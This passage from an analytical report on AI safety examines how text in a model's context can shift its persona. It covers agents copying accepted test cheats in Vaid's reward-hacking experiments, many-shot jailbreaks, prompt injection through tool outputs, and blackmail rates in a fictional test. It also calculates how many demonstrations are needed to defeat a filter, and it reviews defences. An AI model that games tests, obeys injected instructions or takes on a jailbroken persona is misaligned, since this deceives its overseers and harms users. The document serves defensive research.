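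Milgrom and Roberts reach a similar conclusion in *Relying on the Information of Interested Parties* for senders who provide verifiable information. A sophisticated, well-informed decision maker may not need competition among senders. Competition isn't generally enough to protect an unsophisticated one, though it can help when the senders' interests are strongly opposed. Much of the text in a prompt isn't verifiable, so a credulous model is in a worse position than their unsophisticated decision maker.

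Text that seems to come from several writers may also come from one person. In Levy and colleagues' example with ten reports, a single sender misleads the receiver with sets in which six reports contradict the other four. So sources that disagree aren't necessarily independent. *Polarized extremes and the confused centre*, by Levy, Moreno de Barreda and Razin, finds that rival campaigns can also manipulate voters who overlook correlations between the campaigns, even if the voters understand each campaign separately.

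### When other agents supply the context

Vaid (2026), in *Causal Evidence for the Emergence and Spread of Reward Hacking*, ran 17 experiments with 20,111 agents to test whether agents learn to cheat from one another. Each agent received a programming problem in which one of the visible tests expected a wrong answer, so correct code always failed it. Each agent also had instructions not to work around the tests and to report any task it couldn't complete. An agent cheated if it made the faulty test pass, for example by writing code that returned the wrong answer for that one input.

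Agents in teams could also open a file showing the code their teammates had submitted in the previous round. The software labelled code "accepted" if it passed the visible tests and "rejected" otherwise, so it accepted cheats and rejected honest solutions.

Working alone, 7% of agents running OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Luna cheated. In teams, 94% of those that saw a teammate's accepted cheat also cheated, compared with 4% of those that saw only honest work. This comparison isn't randomised, and cheats were more likely to appear on problems that made cheating easy. Vaid also tested the effect directly by planting records. One accepted cheat in them raised the cheating rate from 44% to 96% for GPT-5.6 Luna and from 9% to 86% for GPT-4.1. Claude Opus 5.5 never cheated, and it reported the faulty test in all 84 cases where it saw an accepted cheat.

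The 44% cheating rate with no cheat in the record came mainly from one sentence telling agents that code passing the visible tests would be accepted. Of 68 lone agents given that sentence, 30 cheated. When Vaid removed it and left the record empty, only 4 of 68 team agents cheated. An operator could easily write such a sentence without meaning to encourage cheating.

### Persona, permission or method?

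In Vaid's experiment, all 84 agents copied an accepted cheat when the record attributed it to a teammate, but only 72 of 84 copied the identical cheat when it appeared as their own earlier attempt. One explanation for the copying is persona inference, in which an agent treats the record as evidence that agents like it cheat. But that would predict the opposite result, because an agent's own past behaviour should be stronger evidence about its character than a teammate's.

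Vaid prefers the explanation that agents follow a norm, learning from acceptance what the group tolerates. On this explanation, the Assistant can stay the same character while changing its mind about what is allowed. The effect of the acceptance sentence supports this, since the sentence contains no example of cheating. Agents also often cited the acceptance in their written reasoning. When Vaid added a line saying that an audit had reversed the acceptance and penalised the cheat's author, copying fell from 96% to 68%.

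But 68% is still high for something the group has just punished. In another experiment, an AI reviewer approved only 1 of 172 cheats, yet 59 of the 172 agents who then saw the cheats cheated themselves. Agents may have cheated despite this disapproval simply because correct code kept failing and the record contained code that passed. Knowing the method alone has less effect when an agent works by itself. Showing lone agents a working cheat as an anonymous snippet raised cheating only from 4 to 12 out of 60.

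The cheating carried over to new problems. In the same conversation, 70% of agents that had seen an accepted cheat cheated on a second problem with an empty record, compared with 32% of those whose first record had been empty. When a fresh agent took over with only the first agent's notes, the rates were 39% and 32%. Either a persona or a norm could produce this pattern, because the earlier evidence stayed in the context when the conversation continued and mostly disappeared when a fresh agent took over. All the tasks were of the same kind, so the experiments don't show whether the agents became dishonest in other ways, such as padding an expense claim. For now, permission combined with a working method explains the results better than persona inference does.

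The experiments also included a competing sender. When an honest agent posted a chat message pointing out the faulty test and the rule, cheating fell from 54 to 18 out of 84. A message from the cheater defending the cheat changed nothing. The honest agent may have been more persuasive because teammates could check its claim by running the test. But its warning was much less effective if the record had already labelled the cheat as accepted. In that case 82% of agents still cheated, compared with 20% when there was no label.

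### The same bad examples from different sources

*Emergent Misalignment via In-Context Learning* (Afonin et al., 2025) showed that narrow examples of bad behaviour in a prompt can make a model misbehave on unrelated questions. According to Liu and colleagues, the paper attributes this effect to a conflict between safety and following the context, and found that instructions to prioritise the context strengthened it.

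Liu and colleagues then tested whether the placement of examples matters by giving Gemini 3.1 Pro the same eight harmful answers either as demonstrations of how to respond or as documents to consult. The demonstrations produced about 30 percentage points more misaligned answers on a broad set of questions, while the rate with documents stayed below 1%. Persona inference predicts this difference, because a reckless answer is evidence about whoever wrote it, and only the demonstrations present the Assistant as the writer.

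Another of their results fits less well. When the harmful answers appeared as the model's own turns in a genuine chat history, which should be the best evidence, at most 4.8% of later answers were misaligned. The rate was high only when the prompt also asked the model to keep responding in the same way. Gemini's rate then rose by about 45 points, whether the earlier answers came from its own turns or from a tool. Grok 4.1 gave 35% misaligned answers after bad financial advice in its own turns, but under 2% after the same advice from a tool. The request had no such effect when the earlier answers were safe. Liu and colleagues acknowledge that ordinary instruction-following would produce the same pattern.

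### Who the model thinks it is addressing

A context also contains evidence about the user. *Who's asking?* (Ghandeharioun, Yuan and colleagues, 2024) tested how this affects refusals in Llama 2 13B Chat. Given 100 disguised requests, most of them harmful, the model answered 39%. The researchers then preceded each request with about 100 statements in which the user claimed a certain trait. Most bad traits, such as selfishness, made the model answer less often. Of the four good traits, only curiosity significantly raised the answer rate.

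Ghandeharioun and colleagues suggest that the model distrusts people who vouch for their own goodness. If so, it didn't believe everything it was told, even in 2024. But the statements also led it to refuse harmless requests, so a hundred strange sentences in a row may have made it more likely to refuse, whatever they claimed.

Changing the model's activations directly worked much better. Steering it away from seeing the user as selfish raised the response rate to 52%, a larger effect than steering against refusal itself. Some of these changes led the model to interpret dangerous requests more charitably, so it seems to have remained the same Assistant but with a different belief about the user.

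### Ranking instructions by source

Model developers try to replace the simple sum with a ranking, usually called an instruction hierarchy, which Wallace and colleagues introduced in 2024. *IH-Challenge* (Guo, Ceron Uribe and colleagues, 2026) gives OpenAI's current order, from highest to lowest, as system, developer, user, tool, where "developer" means the business building the application. The model should follow a lower-ranked instruction only if it can do so while satisfying every instruction ranked above it. If a model followed this rule perfectly, a user could never outweigh the system prompt by writing more.

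Real models only approximate it. McCauley, Kan and Martin (2026), in *IH-Benchmark*, tested 32 model configurations on 2,323 conflicts. Some set the user against the system prompt, and others hid an instruction in a tool's output. The table shows how often the higher-ranked source prevailed:

| Model | System over user | User over tool |
| --- | --- | --- |
| GPT-5.4 | 98.3% | 97.2% |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 93.1% | 100% |
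| Grok 4.20 | 92.7% | 61.2% |
| Qwen 3 235B | 60.4% | 5.4% |
| Average of all 32 | 84.6% | 69.6% |

A model can therefore reliably resist override attempts from users but not from web pages. Resistance also depends on the kind of instruction. On average, models resisted 80% of attempts to make them leak information through a tool's output, but only 50% of attempts to change the language or format of the reply. Operators can make models follow a rule more often under direct challenge by telling them to ignore attempts to override it, which raised average compliance from 78% to 93%.

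These scenarios were fixed in advance, and people who can adapt their attacks get models to break the ranking more often. Guo and colleagues report that GPT-5 Mini followed the ranking 84.1% of the time on average across 16 tests, but 63.8% of the time against human testers who adjusted their attacks. After the model was trained on conflicts that another model kept making harder, these figures rose to 94.1% and 88.2%. The training examples may still have gaps. *Improving Instruction Hierarchy by Learning from Goal-Goal Conflicts* (Chen, Kariyappa and colleagues, 2026) reports that existing training sets from OpenAI and NVIDIA contained no cases in which the sources set conflicting goals. Adding such cases improved two smaller models on tasks they hadn't trained on.

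Even a perfect ranking would cover only instructions. In Vaid's experiments, the rule against cheating was in the agents' instructions, and the agents read their teammates' code by opening a file with a tool, the lowest-ranked source. The code contained no instructions to the agents, so they had none to ignore, but most of them still copied it. Removing untrusted text before the model reads it would avoid this problem, but agents often need to read their teammates' code.

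## How much does filtering or rewriting the context help?

Context sanitization means changing the context before the model acts on it. A filter can delete suspect passages, or another model can paraphrase or summarise them. The software can also mark text as untrusted data, or cut off everything beyond a certain length. A blunter option is a classifier that reads the whole request and refuses it if it looks dangerous. *CASCADE Against Jailbreaks* (2026) calls such a classifier an input guard, as distinct from input modification, which changes the prompt, and output guards, which check the request together with the model's reply.

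All of these defences stop some attacks, and the best classifiers now block very few ordinary requests. But if a filter misses a fixed share of demonstrations, a long enough prompt will still get enough of them through to work. Some evidence about a persona also doesn't look like something a filter should remove.

### Why losing information can help

Deleting, paraphrasing, summarising and truncating are all forms of what economists call garbling, a transformation that can lose information but can't add any. Let x be the original text, y the version that the model sees, and G(y | x) the probability that the filter turns x into y. The filter sees only the text, so G doesn't depend on which persona is right. It follows that

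P(y | R) / P(y | A) = Σₓ P(x | y, A) × [P(x | R) / P(x | A)]

The likelihood ratio of the filtered text is an average of the ratios of all the original texts that could have produced it. For a reader who knows how the filter works, filtering can weaken strong evidence but can't create evidence stronger than the strongest of those originals.

The statistician David Blackwell proved in the 1950s that garbled information is never more useful to a rational decision maker than the original, whatever the decision. This is because anyone who has the original can apply the same filter herself and act on the result. Blackwell also proved the converse, that if one source of information is at least as useful as another for every decision, the second is a garbling of the first.

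So an informed receiver would gain nothing from this kind of filter. It can help a language model only because the model makes mistakes with the full text, such as treating staged demonstrations as real evidence.

Filtering can also mislead a credulous model, which reads what is left as if nothing had been removed. Suppose an accurate record contains two grants and eight refusals, which together divide the odds of the rule-breaking persona, R, by 4,096. If a summary leaves out the refusals as uneventful, the two grants multiply those odds by 16. A filter that deletes every sentence addressed to an AI would also delete a warning that the examples below it show how not to behave.

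Marking text as untrusted differs from filtering or rewriting it because a label can add information about where a passage came from, which the passage itself can't establish. Blackwell's theorem therefore doesn't rule out a benefit, even for a perfect reasoner. The model still has to use the label. Gemini 2.5 Pro used Metales and colleagues' notes about reprints, but Llama 3.2 3B apparently did not.

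### How many demonstrations must a filter catch?

In the running example, five demonstrations make R the more probable persona, so the filter can let through at most four. It must catch 16 of 20 demonstrations, 96 of 100, or 252 of 256.

Suppose that the filter misses each demonstration with a fixed probability, independently of the others. The table shows the chance that at least five get through:

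| Demonstrations in the prompt | Filter misses 10% | Filter misses 1% |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 20 | 4.3% | 0.0001% |
| 50 | 56.9% | 0.01% |
| 100 | 97.6% | 0.3% |
| 500 | over 99.9% | 56.0% |
| 1,000 | over 99.9% | 97.1% |

Making the filter ten times better only means the prompt has to be about ten times longer. Paraphrasing has the same weakness. If it removes 90% of each demonstration's log-likelihood ratio, R needs 50 demonstrations instead of five.

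Limiting the total number of demonstrations helps more. If the context has room for only 100, the filter with a 1% miss rate fails 0.3% of the time, although someone who can make 200 independent attempts still has about an even chance of succeeding at least once. Summarising everything to a fixed length may not limit the evidence, because a few words are enough to record that the assistant granted all 500 requests.

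If the system refuses the whole request as soon as it flags one demonstration, attacks with more demonstrations are easier to catch. With a classifier that misses 10% of demonstrations, the chance that five all get through is 1 in 100,000. But false alarms also accumulate with length. If the classifier wrongly flags 0.1% of harmless passages, the system would refuse 39% of harmless documents with 500 passages.

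In practice, a filter's misses are correlated. If it overlooks one passage, it will probably overlook others like it, so its average miss rate is a poor guide to how it will handle a prompt written to get past it.

### Tests of modified prompts

Anil and colleagues tested two defences that add text to the prompt without removing any. Without a defence, prompts with 205 demonstrations and requests involving deception succeeded 61% of the time. Adding examples of refusals before the prompt reduced the success rate only to 54%, while adding warnings about jailbreaks before and after the prompt reduced it to 2%.

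This fits the arithmetic of the running example, where each refusal cancels only one grant but a warning can change how the model interprets all of them at once. Anil and colleagues did not measure how much the warnings would affect ordinary use, leaving that to future work.

Ackerman and Panickssery (2025), in *Mitigating Many-Shot Jailbreaking*, tested a defence that removes something. Chat software uses special markers to separate the user's turns from the assistant's, and a filter can strip out any markers that a user has typed. A staged conversation then no longer looks like the model's own history. They assumed that an attacker would respond by labelling the turns in some other way. The table shows how often Llama 3.1 8B, a small model from 2024, still responded appropriately after the longest prompts they tried (28 demonstrations for the third set of harmful requests and 48 for the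 others), as judged by Claude 3.5 Sonnet:

| What the demonstrations showed | Official markers | Other labels |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Harmful requests, first set | 56% | 99% |
| Harmful requests, second set | 71% | 100% |
| Harmful requests, third set | 79% | 100% |
| Insulting the user | 4% | 27% |

Persona inference predicts an improvement, as it did when Liu and colleagues presented bad answers as documents instead of demonstrations. But Ackerman and Panickssery suspect that the model resisted partly because it was too weak to make sense of unfamiliar labels. Anil and colleagues found that relabelling the turns changed the starting point of their power law but not the speed of learning, and seemed if anything to make the attack more effective. Stripping markers is cheap and worth doing, but these results are a poor guide to how much it protects a more capable model. (Ackerman and Panickssery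 got their best results by combining it with further training.)

Other filters deal with prompt injection, in which a web page, email or tool result contains instructions meant to hijack the model. *CommandSans* (2025) describes a filter that deletes all instructions to AI systems from tool outputs, without trying to decide which ones are malicious. On AgentDojo, a test of agents that use tools, the filter cut the success rate of attacks from 34% to 3% without making the agents worse at their tasks.

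That is a large reduction, but the filter targets commands, and evidence about a persona needn't contain any. This kind of filter would presumably not have changed the code that Vaid's agents copied.

Low success rates against a fixed set of attacks can also be very misleading. In *The Attacker Moves Second*, Nasr, Carlini and colleagues (2025) adapted their attacks to 12 published defences, including text marking and input classifiers. They succeeded more than 90% of the time against most of the defences, although most of the original papers had reported attack success rates near zero. The 2% and 3% figures above don't come from adaptive tests, so they are better read as results against attackers who don't know about the defence.

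### Classifiers that also read the reply

Anthropic's *Constitutional Classifiers* (2025) describes a system with one classifier for the user's input and another for the model's output. On a sample of 5,000 real conversations, the system raised the refusal rate by 0.38 percentage points, or about 19 conversations. It also increased the compute needed to run the model by 23.7%.

Cunningham, Wei and colleagues (2026), in *Constitutional Classifiers++*, replaced the input classifier with one that judges the reply together with the request. This makes it harder to hide a harmful answer in language that looks harmless by itself. They also added a small first stage that screens all traffic and passes suspicious exchanges to a classifier that needs more compute. False alarms in the first stage use some computing time but don't lead to a refusal. In the final version, the first stage uses the main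 model's activations, which the model computes anyway. When Anthropic ran this version on real traffic without letting it block anything, it flagged 0.05% of exchanges. It used less than a fortieth of the compute needed by the first classifier that judged requests and replies together.

The testers in this work could adapt their attacks as they tried to get detailed answers to eight questions about chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons. A failure counted as serious if one attack got more than five of the questions answered in at least half the detail an unprotected model would give. The older design had 13 serious failures in 695,000 queries. The classifier that judged whole exchanges had two in 226,000. At the older design's rate it would have had about four, so the difference could be luck. A two-stage version that uses less compute had five in 569,000. Together, the two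 newer designs had seven serious failures, compared with about 15 expected at the old rate, which is better evidence of an improvement.

Testers spent more than 1,700 hours on the final system, and none found an attack that got all eight questions answered in as much detail as an unprotected model would give. But experts outside the bounty programme did find attacks on the earlier two-stage version that worked across the questions, though it took them substantial effort and automated tools.

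Attacks that get through may also be less useful to the attacker. Cunningham and colleagues tested Claude Opus 4 on difficult science questions with two jailbreaks of the kind that had evaded the older classifiers. Its accuracy fell from 74.2% to 32.3% with one and 49% with the other.

These results are much more encouraging than those of Nasr and colleagues, but the classifiers have a narrower task. They look for a few dangerous subjects and can check the model's output. They don't check whether the model is still playing the Assistant. If a prompt made the model rude, dishonest or reckless about money, a classifier for weapons questions isn't designed to catch that.

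### Evidence that looks harmless

A filter that searches for harmful content can miss evidence for a bad persona if that evidence looks harmless. Radmard (2025), in *I Am Large, I Contain Multitudes*, tested whether a persona could pass from one context to another through yes-or-no answers to meaningless questions.

Radmard first prompted a model to be either safe or reckless on one subject, such as medical advice, and had it answer questions on that subject. Radmard then asked the model nonsense questions about things like whistling teaspoons and recorded the probabilities it assigned to "yes" and "no". The questions that best distinguished the two personas went into a new context, each with the answer that was more probable under one persona than under the other. This context contained no harmful advice and no description of either persona.

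In most cases, answers taken from the reckless persona made reckless advice more likely in the new context than random answers to the same questions did. In Mistral Small 24B, the effect also spread to other safety subjects. The effect was less consistent in Llama 3.1 8B, whose financial advice hardly changed.

The running example shows how weak evidence of this kind can add up. Suppose an answer has a probability of 60% under R and 40% under the Assistant, A. Each such answer multiplies the odds of R by 1.5, so 18 of them raise R from 1 in 1,000 to better than even. No single answer is suspicious, and deleting a few would hardly matter.

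Radmard's experiment doesn't show that nonsense answers can do this to a deployed assistant. Radmard used two fairly small models, chose questions to make the effect as large as possible, and measured the probabilities of prewritten replies rather than letting the models write their own. The effect also reversed in Mistral when Radmard removed the persona prompt before collecting the yes-or-no answers but left the dangerous advice in place. Radmard suggests that the model may have adopted a defensive persona after seeing advice that nothing in the context explained. Whatever the cause, the reversal means that the direction of the effect can be hard to predict.

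*Model Hypnosis* (Boix-Adsera and Tessler, 2026) found a related effect in newer models. Individual wording choices in an irrelevant passage had weak effects that added up, roughly on the log-odds scale. Qwen3-8B answered yes to a moral question 6% of the time after one version of a short story, and 99.93% of the time after a paraphrase with the same meaning. For GPT-5.6 Terra, different typos in a story moved the rate from 31% to 87%. All the tests used questions with two possible answers, so they show that harmless-looking text can control a choice, but they don't show that it can select a character.

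In preliminary tests, the relative effects of these cues could persist even when Boix-Adsera and Tessler paraphrased the surrounding text. Rewriting the cues themselves should work better, since a program that chose its own wording would break up the pattern and a spell-checker would remove the typos. But in some experiments the cue was the choice of animals in a list, which any faithful paraphrase would keep.

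Filters could remove text that is irrelevant to the task, whether or not it looks harmful. That would remove the nonsense questions and the list of animals. It would help less when the evidence is in text the model has to read, such as a document it has to summarise. Output guards don't need to spot the evidence, but they act only when they can recognise the resulting behaviour.

### The cost to legitimate users

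Evidence in the context brings out a rule-breaking persona in the same way that it makes ordinary customisation possible. A games company supplies sample dialogue so that the model will sound like a pirate, a novelist sets up a villain, and a teacher includes marked essays to show how strict the model should be. A filter that removes 90% of the evidence from every demonstration would make these users supply ten times as many demonstrations. Anil and colleagues warn that if jailbreaks with many demonstrations use the same mechanism as other in-context learning, it may be hard to block one without damaging the other.

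Software could reduce this problem by filtering according to source, leaving the operator's demonstrations alone and filtering only the text that an agent fetches from the web. This would protect the games company, but the novelist and the teacher may be ordinary users, and their messages can look much like an attacker's.

Even an obviously malicious passage can be useful to the model. *A Sentence Relation-Based Approach to Sanitizing Malicious Instructions* (2026) gives the example of an email spam detector. The filter should remove instructions to the model but keep the content the model needs to classify the email. But an email that tells the recipient's software to forward all their messages is very likely to be malicious, and deleting that instruction deletes some of the best evidence, which is the loss Blackwell's theorem describes. Marking the instruction as untrusted would keep the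 evidence, but the model might obey the instruction.

Developers have had to make these trade-offs in public. *Anthropic loosens Claude Fable 5's biology safeguards* (Constantin, 2026) reports that Anthropic cut the model's biology blocks by about 85% in August to reduce false alarms, while still barring dual-use work such as virology and toxicology. *The Cage Is in the Table Now*, a blog post by paddo (2026), describes Anthropic's own results from a month later, which showed that cybersecurity safeguards lowered Claude Fable 5.1's score on Terminal-Bench, a test of command-line work, by 5.1 points on tasks unrelated to cybersecurity. Safeguards can therefore hinder one group of users considerably even when the false alarm rate across all traffic looks tiny.

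### What developers deploy

OpenAI and Anthropic both combine classifiers with other defences. OpenAI's September 2026 account of GPT-6 Astra's safeguards lists refusals trained into the model, classifiers that monitor the system, and offline detection of misuse. The model refuses 91.5% of requests on OpenAI's set of cybersecurity jailbreak tests, leaving 8.5% for the other layers. OpenAI also says it has improved the safeguards' ability to take several conversations into account. A filter that judges each conversation separately can't detect repeated attempts across conversations.

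Anthropic's figures show why the type of test matters. After a jailbreak prompted US export controls on Claude Fable 5, the company added a classifier that blocks that one known technique in over 99% of cases, as Poireault (2026) reports in *Anthropic's Fable 5 and Mythos 5 Are Back with New Security Guardrails*. The September system card for Claude Fable 5.1 gives a broader but less precise result, that Anthropic found no evidence of a jailbreak of critical severity. According to the same card, Claude Mythos 5.1 gave undesirable responses to single harmful requests somewhat more often than other recent Claude models, but safety instructions in the system prompt improved its responses. Adding text to the context therefore still helps in 2026, as it did in Anil and colleagues' test.

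A vaccine researcher and someone who wants a weapon may send the same text, and a filter that reads only the text can't treat them differently. Verifying users gives the developer evidence about them that doesn't come from the prompt. Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2, for example, are the same underlying model. According to Anthropic's *Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2* (2026), Fable has strong cybersecurity and biology safeguards and is available to everyone, while organisations doing beneficial work in those fields can apply for Mythos through a verification programme.

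## Can a model be trained so that context cannot overturn its persona?

Besides filtering the text a model receives, developers can train the model to respond differently to the same text. Current models could improve a lot in this respect. *ContextEcho* (2026) tested 23 models from ten organisations and found that some drifted well away from their usual persona during long coding sessions. Compacting the context, which agent software does when a session gets too long, did not reliably undo the drift.

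In the running example, to keep the rule-breaking persona, R, from displacing the Assistant, A, a developer can lower the prior odds of R, set them to zero, cap the context's likelihood ratio, or teach the model to discount text that someone chose for its effect. The example's numbers illustrate how these strategies compare but don't predict how a real model would behave.

### Making bad personas rarer

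Making R a thousand times rarer only raises the number of demonstrations an attacker needs from five to ten, but it helps much more against accidental shifts to R. For an exact Bayesian, Ville's inequality limits the chance that honest text from A ever brings R to even odds. Making R rarer lowers that limit from 1 in 999 to about 1 in a million.

One way to lower the prior is to add good AI role models to the training text. *Alignment Pretraining* (Tice, Radmard and colleagues, 2026) compared models with 6.9 billion parameters that differed only in their training text about AI. About 1% of one model's training text was synthetic stories, articles and papers in which an AI faces a high-stakes choice and acts well. The test questions offered a good action and a bad one that would, for example, help an AI gain power or avoid shutdown.

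On questions whose scenarios resembled the synthetic documents, the base model chose the bad action 45% of the time without the extra text and 9% of the time with it. On questions with no matching documents, the rate fell from 40% to 6%. Some of the difference remained after post-training. With a system prompt asking for helpful, honest and harmless behaviour, the rates were 34% without the extra text and 9% with it. The extra text lowered average scores on seven tests of general ability by 2 to 4 percentage points. The behaviour questions did not push the models to misbehave, so the results are better evidence about the prior than about resistance to a hostile context.

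The same kind of text had much less effect on a stronger model. OpenAI's *How far does alignment midtraining generalize?* (March 2026) describes three copies of a model similar to o4-mini. Before reasoning training, one copy was trained on text about well-behaved AIs, one on text about badly behaved AIs and one on neither. On Tice and colleagues' questions, the copies ranked in the expected order, but by smaller margins. In most chat tests, the copies trained on good and bad examples behaved similarly, and in tests of agents the three copies did not differ significantly. OpenAI left out safety training to isolate the effect of the text, so the experiment doesn't show how the text and safety training would work together.

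Kutasov, Jermyn and colleagues (2026), in *Teaching Claude Why*, report better results at Anthropic with a different mixture. Training on documents about Claude's constitution and stories about AIs that live up to it cut the rate of blackmail in a fictional test from 65% to 19%. They also found that such improvements lasted through reinforcement learning.

They also trained Claude Sonnet 4 on about 10,000 examples of an assistant passing up a chance to misbehave, in scenarios much like the test. This reduced misbehaviour only from 22% to 15%, but the rate fell to about 3% when the assistant in the examples also gave good ethical reasons. The likelihood ratio may explain the difference, since a bad character might behave well for many reasons but is less likely to explain sincerely why it should. Training on conversations in which the model advised a user about the user's own ethical dilemma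 worked equally well with a small fraction of the text. The model faced no temptation in those conversations, so its good behaviour carried over to a different kind of situation, as persona inference predicts.

Claude Sonnet 4 misbehaved much more often in one of the tests when the prompt gave the AI a name other than Claude. Training can therefore make bad behaviour rare in the Claude character without reducing it as much in other AI characters, and a prompt can assign the model one of those characters instead.

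Further training can also easily displace a character that a model has learned mostly from descriptions. In *Stress-testing Alignment Midtraining*, Baines, Bostock and colleagues (2026) trained GLM-4.5-Air on 190 million tokens about dispatchers who choose ships according to a charter instead of for profit. They then trained it on 8,192 examples in which both motives led to the same choice. When the motives later conflicted, the model followed the charter 90% of the time. Replacing 164 of the examples with ones that favoured profit reduced this to 13%, although the model still endorsed the charter about as often when asked. This shows that a model's description of its own values can be a poor guide to its choices. The 164 examples changed the model's weights, however, and the same number of demonstrations in a prompt might not have the same effect.

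Character training works on the Assistant more directly. In *Open Character Training*, Lambert, Hubinger and colleagues (2025) trained three open-weight models to play 11 personas, ranging from deeply caring to malevolent. Part of the training data was synthetic text in which the model reflects on its own character. They report that these personas withstood adversarial prompts better than personas set by a system prompt or by activation steering. The advantage over system prompts is unsurprising, since an attacker's text can outweigh a system prompt.

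In *Synthetic Persona Pretraining*, Minder, Moskvoretskii and colleagues (2026) introduced the desired persona at the start of pre-training. In about 10% of the documents, they inserted short first-person comments in which the persona judges the preceding text by a written constitution. Post-training then attached this persona to the Assistant. In models with 3 billion parameters, the method improved average resistance across eight sets of jailbreaks and generally preserved ability. Adding the comments only at the end of pre-training worked at least as well against jailbreaks. But only the models that had seen them from the start made better choices in unfamiliar moral dilemmas, so a model can become harder to jailbreak without acquiring better values.

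### Removing bad personas altogether

No text can bring back a persona with a prior of zero, but ordinary training reduces a persona's weight more and more slowly as the persona gets rarer.

Suppose that A always gives the reply the developer wants and R never does. If R has weight w, the model gives the desired reply with probability 1 − w, and its log loss is −log(1 − w). Let θ be the log-odds of R. Then

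d/dθ [−log(1 − w)] = w

Gradient descent changes θ in proportion to this slope. When R has a weight of 1 in a million, each training example pushes it down only a thousandth as hard as when its weight was 1 in 1,000, so w falls roughly in proportion to 1 over the number of training steps. Reaching 1 in a million takes about a thousand times as much training as reaching 1 in 1,000, and w never reaches zero. Real training uses more complicated methods and doesn't adjust one persona at a time, but it has the same basic problem, because it can't correct a persona that never affects the model's replies during training.

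A developer could instead try to keep bad characters out of the training text. Tice and colleagues also trained a model on text from which they had removed most discussion of AI and of hostile non-human minds, replacing about 9% of the pre-training data. It still chose the bad action 31% of the time, compared with 9% for the model with added role models. Human villains were still in the text, and a model could give an AI the personality of one. Tice and colleagues suggest that the filtered model also lacked examples of AIs considering a bad option and rejecting it.

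Removing the human villains too would make the model less useful. A model that had never read about liars would struggle to write a convincing one, help someone understand a fraud or notice that a user was staging evidence. The developer wants a model that fully understands R but assigns no probability to the Assistant being R. Filtering can't produce that, because the model learns about R from the same text that makes R available as a character.

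### Limiting how much text can count

In the running example, a 1% suspicion of perfect staging means that text can multiply the odds of R by at most 100, so R's posterior can't exceed 9.1%. If training could build in such a cap, the chance of granting the next request would never exceed 25.5%. A cap also makes a lower prior far more useful. If the prior is 1 in a million, the posterior can't exceed 0.01%, however many demonstrations the context contains.

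Making later demonstrations count for less is not the same as capping the total. If the evidence from n demonstrations grows in proportion to nᵃ, it has no upper limit for any a above zero, so R always reaches even odds eventually. With the running example's numbers, Bigelow and colleagues' crossover formula gives the number of demonstrations the attacker needs:

| How the evidence grows | Prior of 1 in 1,000 | Prior of 1 in a million |
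| --- | --- | --- |
| In proportion to n | 5 | 10 |
| As n^0.5 | 25 | 100 |
| As n^0.25 | 617 | about 9,900 |
| As n^0.1 | about 9.4 million | about 9.7 billion |
| Capped at a factor of 100 | Never | Never |

No current context window would hold 9.4 million demonstrations, but very slow growth still gives much less protection than a cap against stronger demonstrations. If each demonstration provides twice as much evidence, the required number falls by a factor of 2^(1/a). With a = 0.1, that factor is 1,024, which reduces 9.4 million demonstrations to about 9,200.

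Statisticians face a similar problem when their model of the data is only roughly right. Given enough data, a Bayesian can become almost certain of a conclusion that rests on small errors in the model. A standard remedy in robust Bayesian statistics is to temper the likelihood by raising it to a power, η, between 0 and 1:

posterior ∝ prior × likelihood^η

A fixed η has the same effect as a low value of K, Arora and colleagues' efficiency parameter, so the attacker only has to write a longer prompt.

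η produces a cap only if it shrinks as the text grows. One method, the coarsened posterior, assumes that the observed data are a slightly corrupted version of the data the statistician's model describes. A common approximation sets η to c / (c + n), so that n demonstrations count as cn / (c + n), which is always less than c. In the running example, setting c to 3.32 gives a cap of 100, and five demonstrations then count as about two.

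Developers can't set η directly in a language model, but they can limit its activations. The method of Lu and colleagues, activation capping, sets a minimum position along the Assistant Axis. If h is the vector of activations, v is the axis (scaled to length 1) and τ is the minimum, the software replaces h with

h − v × min(⟨h, v⟩ − τ, 0)

Here ⟨h, v⟩ is the model's position along the axis. If τ is 4 and the position is 1, the software adds 3v and moves it to 4. If the position is 6, nothing changes. If the log-odds of R depend linearly on the activations, as Bigelow and colleagues assume, this minimum also limits how far evidence can shift those log-odds through the axis.

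Lu and colleagues set the minimum near the Assistant's usual position and applied it in 8 of the 64 layers of Qwen 3 32B and 16 of the 80 layers of Llama 3.3 70B. Across 1,100 jailbreaks that assign the model a bad persona, harmful replies fell by nearly 60%. Scores held up on four benchmarks covering instruction-following, knowledge, mathematics and emotional intelligence. They chose the best of many settings using these same tests, so the results may slightly overstate how well it works.

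A 60% reduction still leaves 40% of the harmful replies. The limit applies to only one direction, and a prompt can act through other directions or mislead the Assistant without changing its character. Lu and colleagues note that they did not test frontier models or models trained for reasoning. None of the four benchmarks measures how well a model plays a character on request, the ability this method seems most likely to damage.

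### Discounting evidence that someone chose

A cap treats all text alike, but an ideal reader would discount only what someone had selected. Suppose that a user shows the model a genuine conversation in which an assistant granted five requests in a row. The user looked through N such conversations and would have shown one with five grants if any existed. The likelihood ratio is then

[1 − (1 − 0.8⁵)ᴺ] / [1 − (1 − 0.2⁵)ᴺ]

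| Conversations searched, N | Likelihood ratio | Posterior of R |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 1 | 1,024 | 50.6% |
| 10 | 307 | 23.5% |
| 100 | 32 | 3.1% |
| 1,000 | 3.7 | 0.4% |
| 10,000 | 1.04 | 0.1% |

The model receives the same text in every row, so it can't calculate the right discount from the text alone. The discount also depends on who supplied the conversation, what that person wanted, how many other conversations they could have shown, and how common such people are. Chat software could provide some of this information, for example by recording which passages a user pasted in or how often an account has tried similar prompts, but the user's aims are much harder to establish.

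Current training methods take a shortcut by teaching the model to ignore certain kinds of text. In consistency training, the developer takes a request that the model handles well, adds an irrelevant cue such as jailbreak text, and trains the model to respond as it did without the cue. In the running example, the model learns to treat the added text as if it had a likelihood ratio of one.

Irpan, Turner and colleagues (2025), in *Consistency Training Helps Stop Sycophancy and Jailbreaks*, tested two versions. One trains the model to write the same reply with and without the cue, while the other trains it to have similar activations at the end of the prompt. They used between 830 and 1,330 training examples, depending on the model, and kept only cases in which the model refused the plain request but granted the jailbroken one. The results for Gemini 2.5 Flash were:

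| Test | Before | Matching replies | Matching activations |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Jailbreaks that succeeded, ClearHarm | 67.8% | 2.9% | 52.2% |
| Jailbreaks that succeeded, WildguardTest | 47.2% | 8.4% | 24.0% |
| Harmless requests answered, XSTest | 89.5% | 77.9% | 81.4% |
| Harmless requests answered, WildJailbreak | 98.1% | 73.1% | 95.2% |

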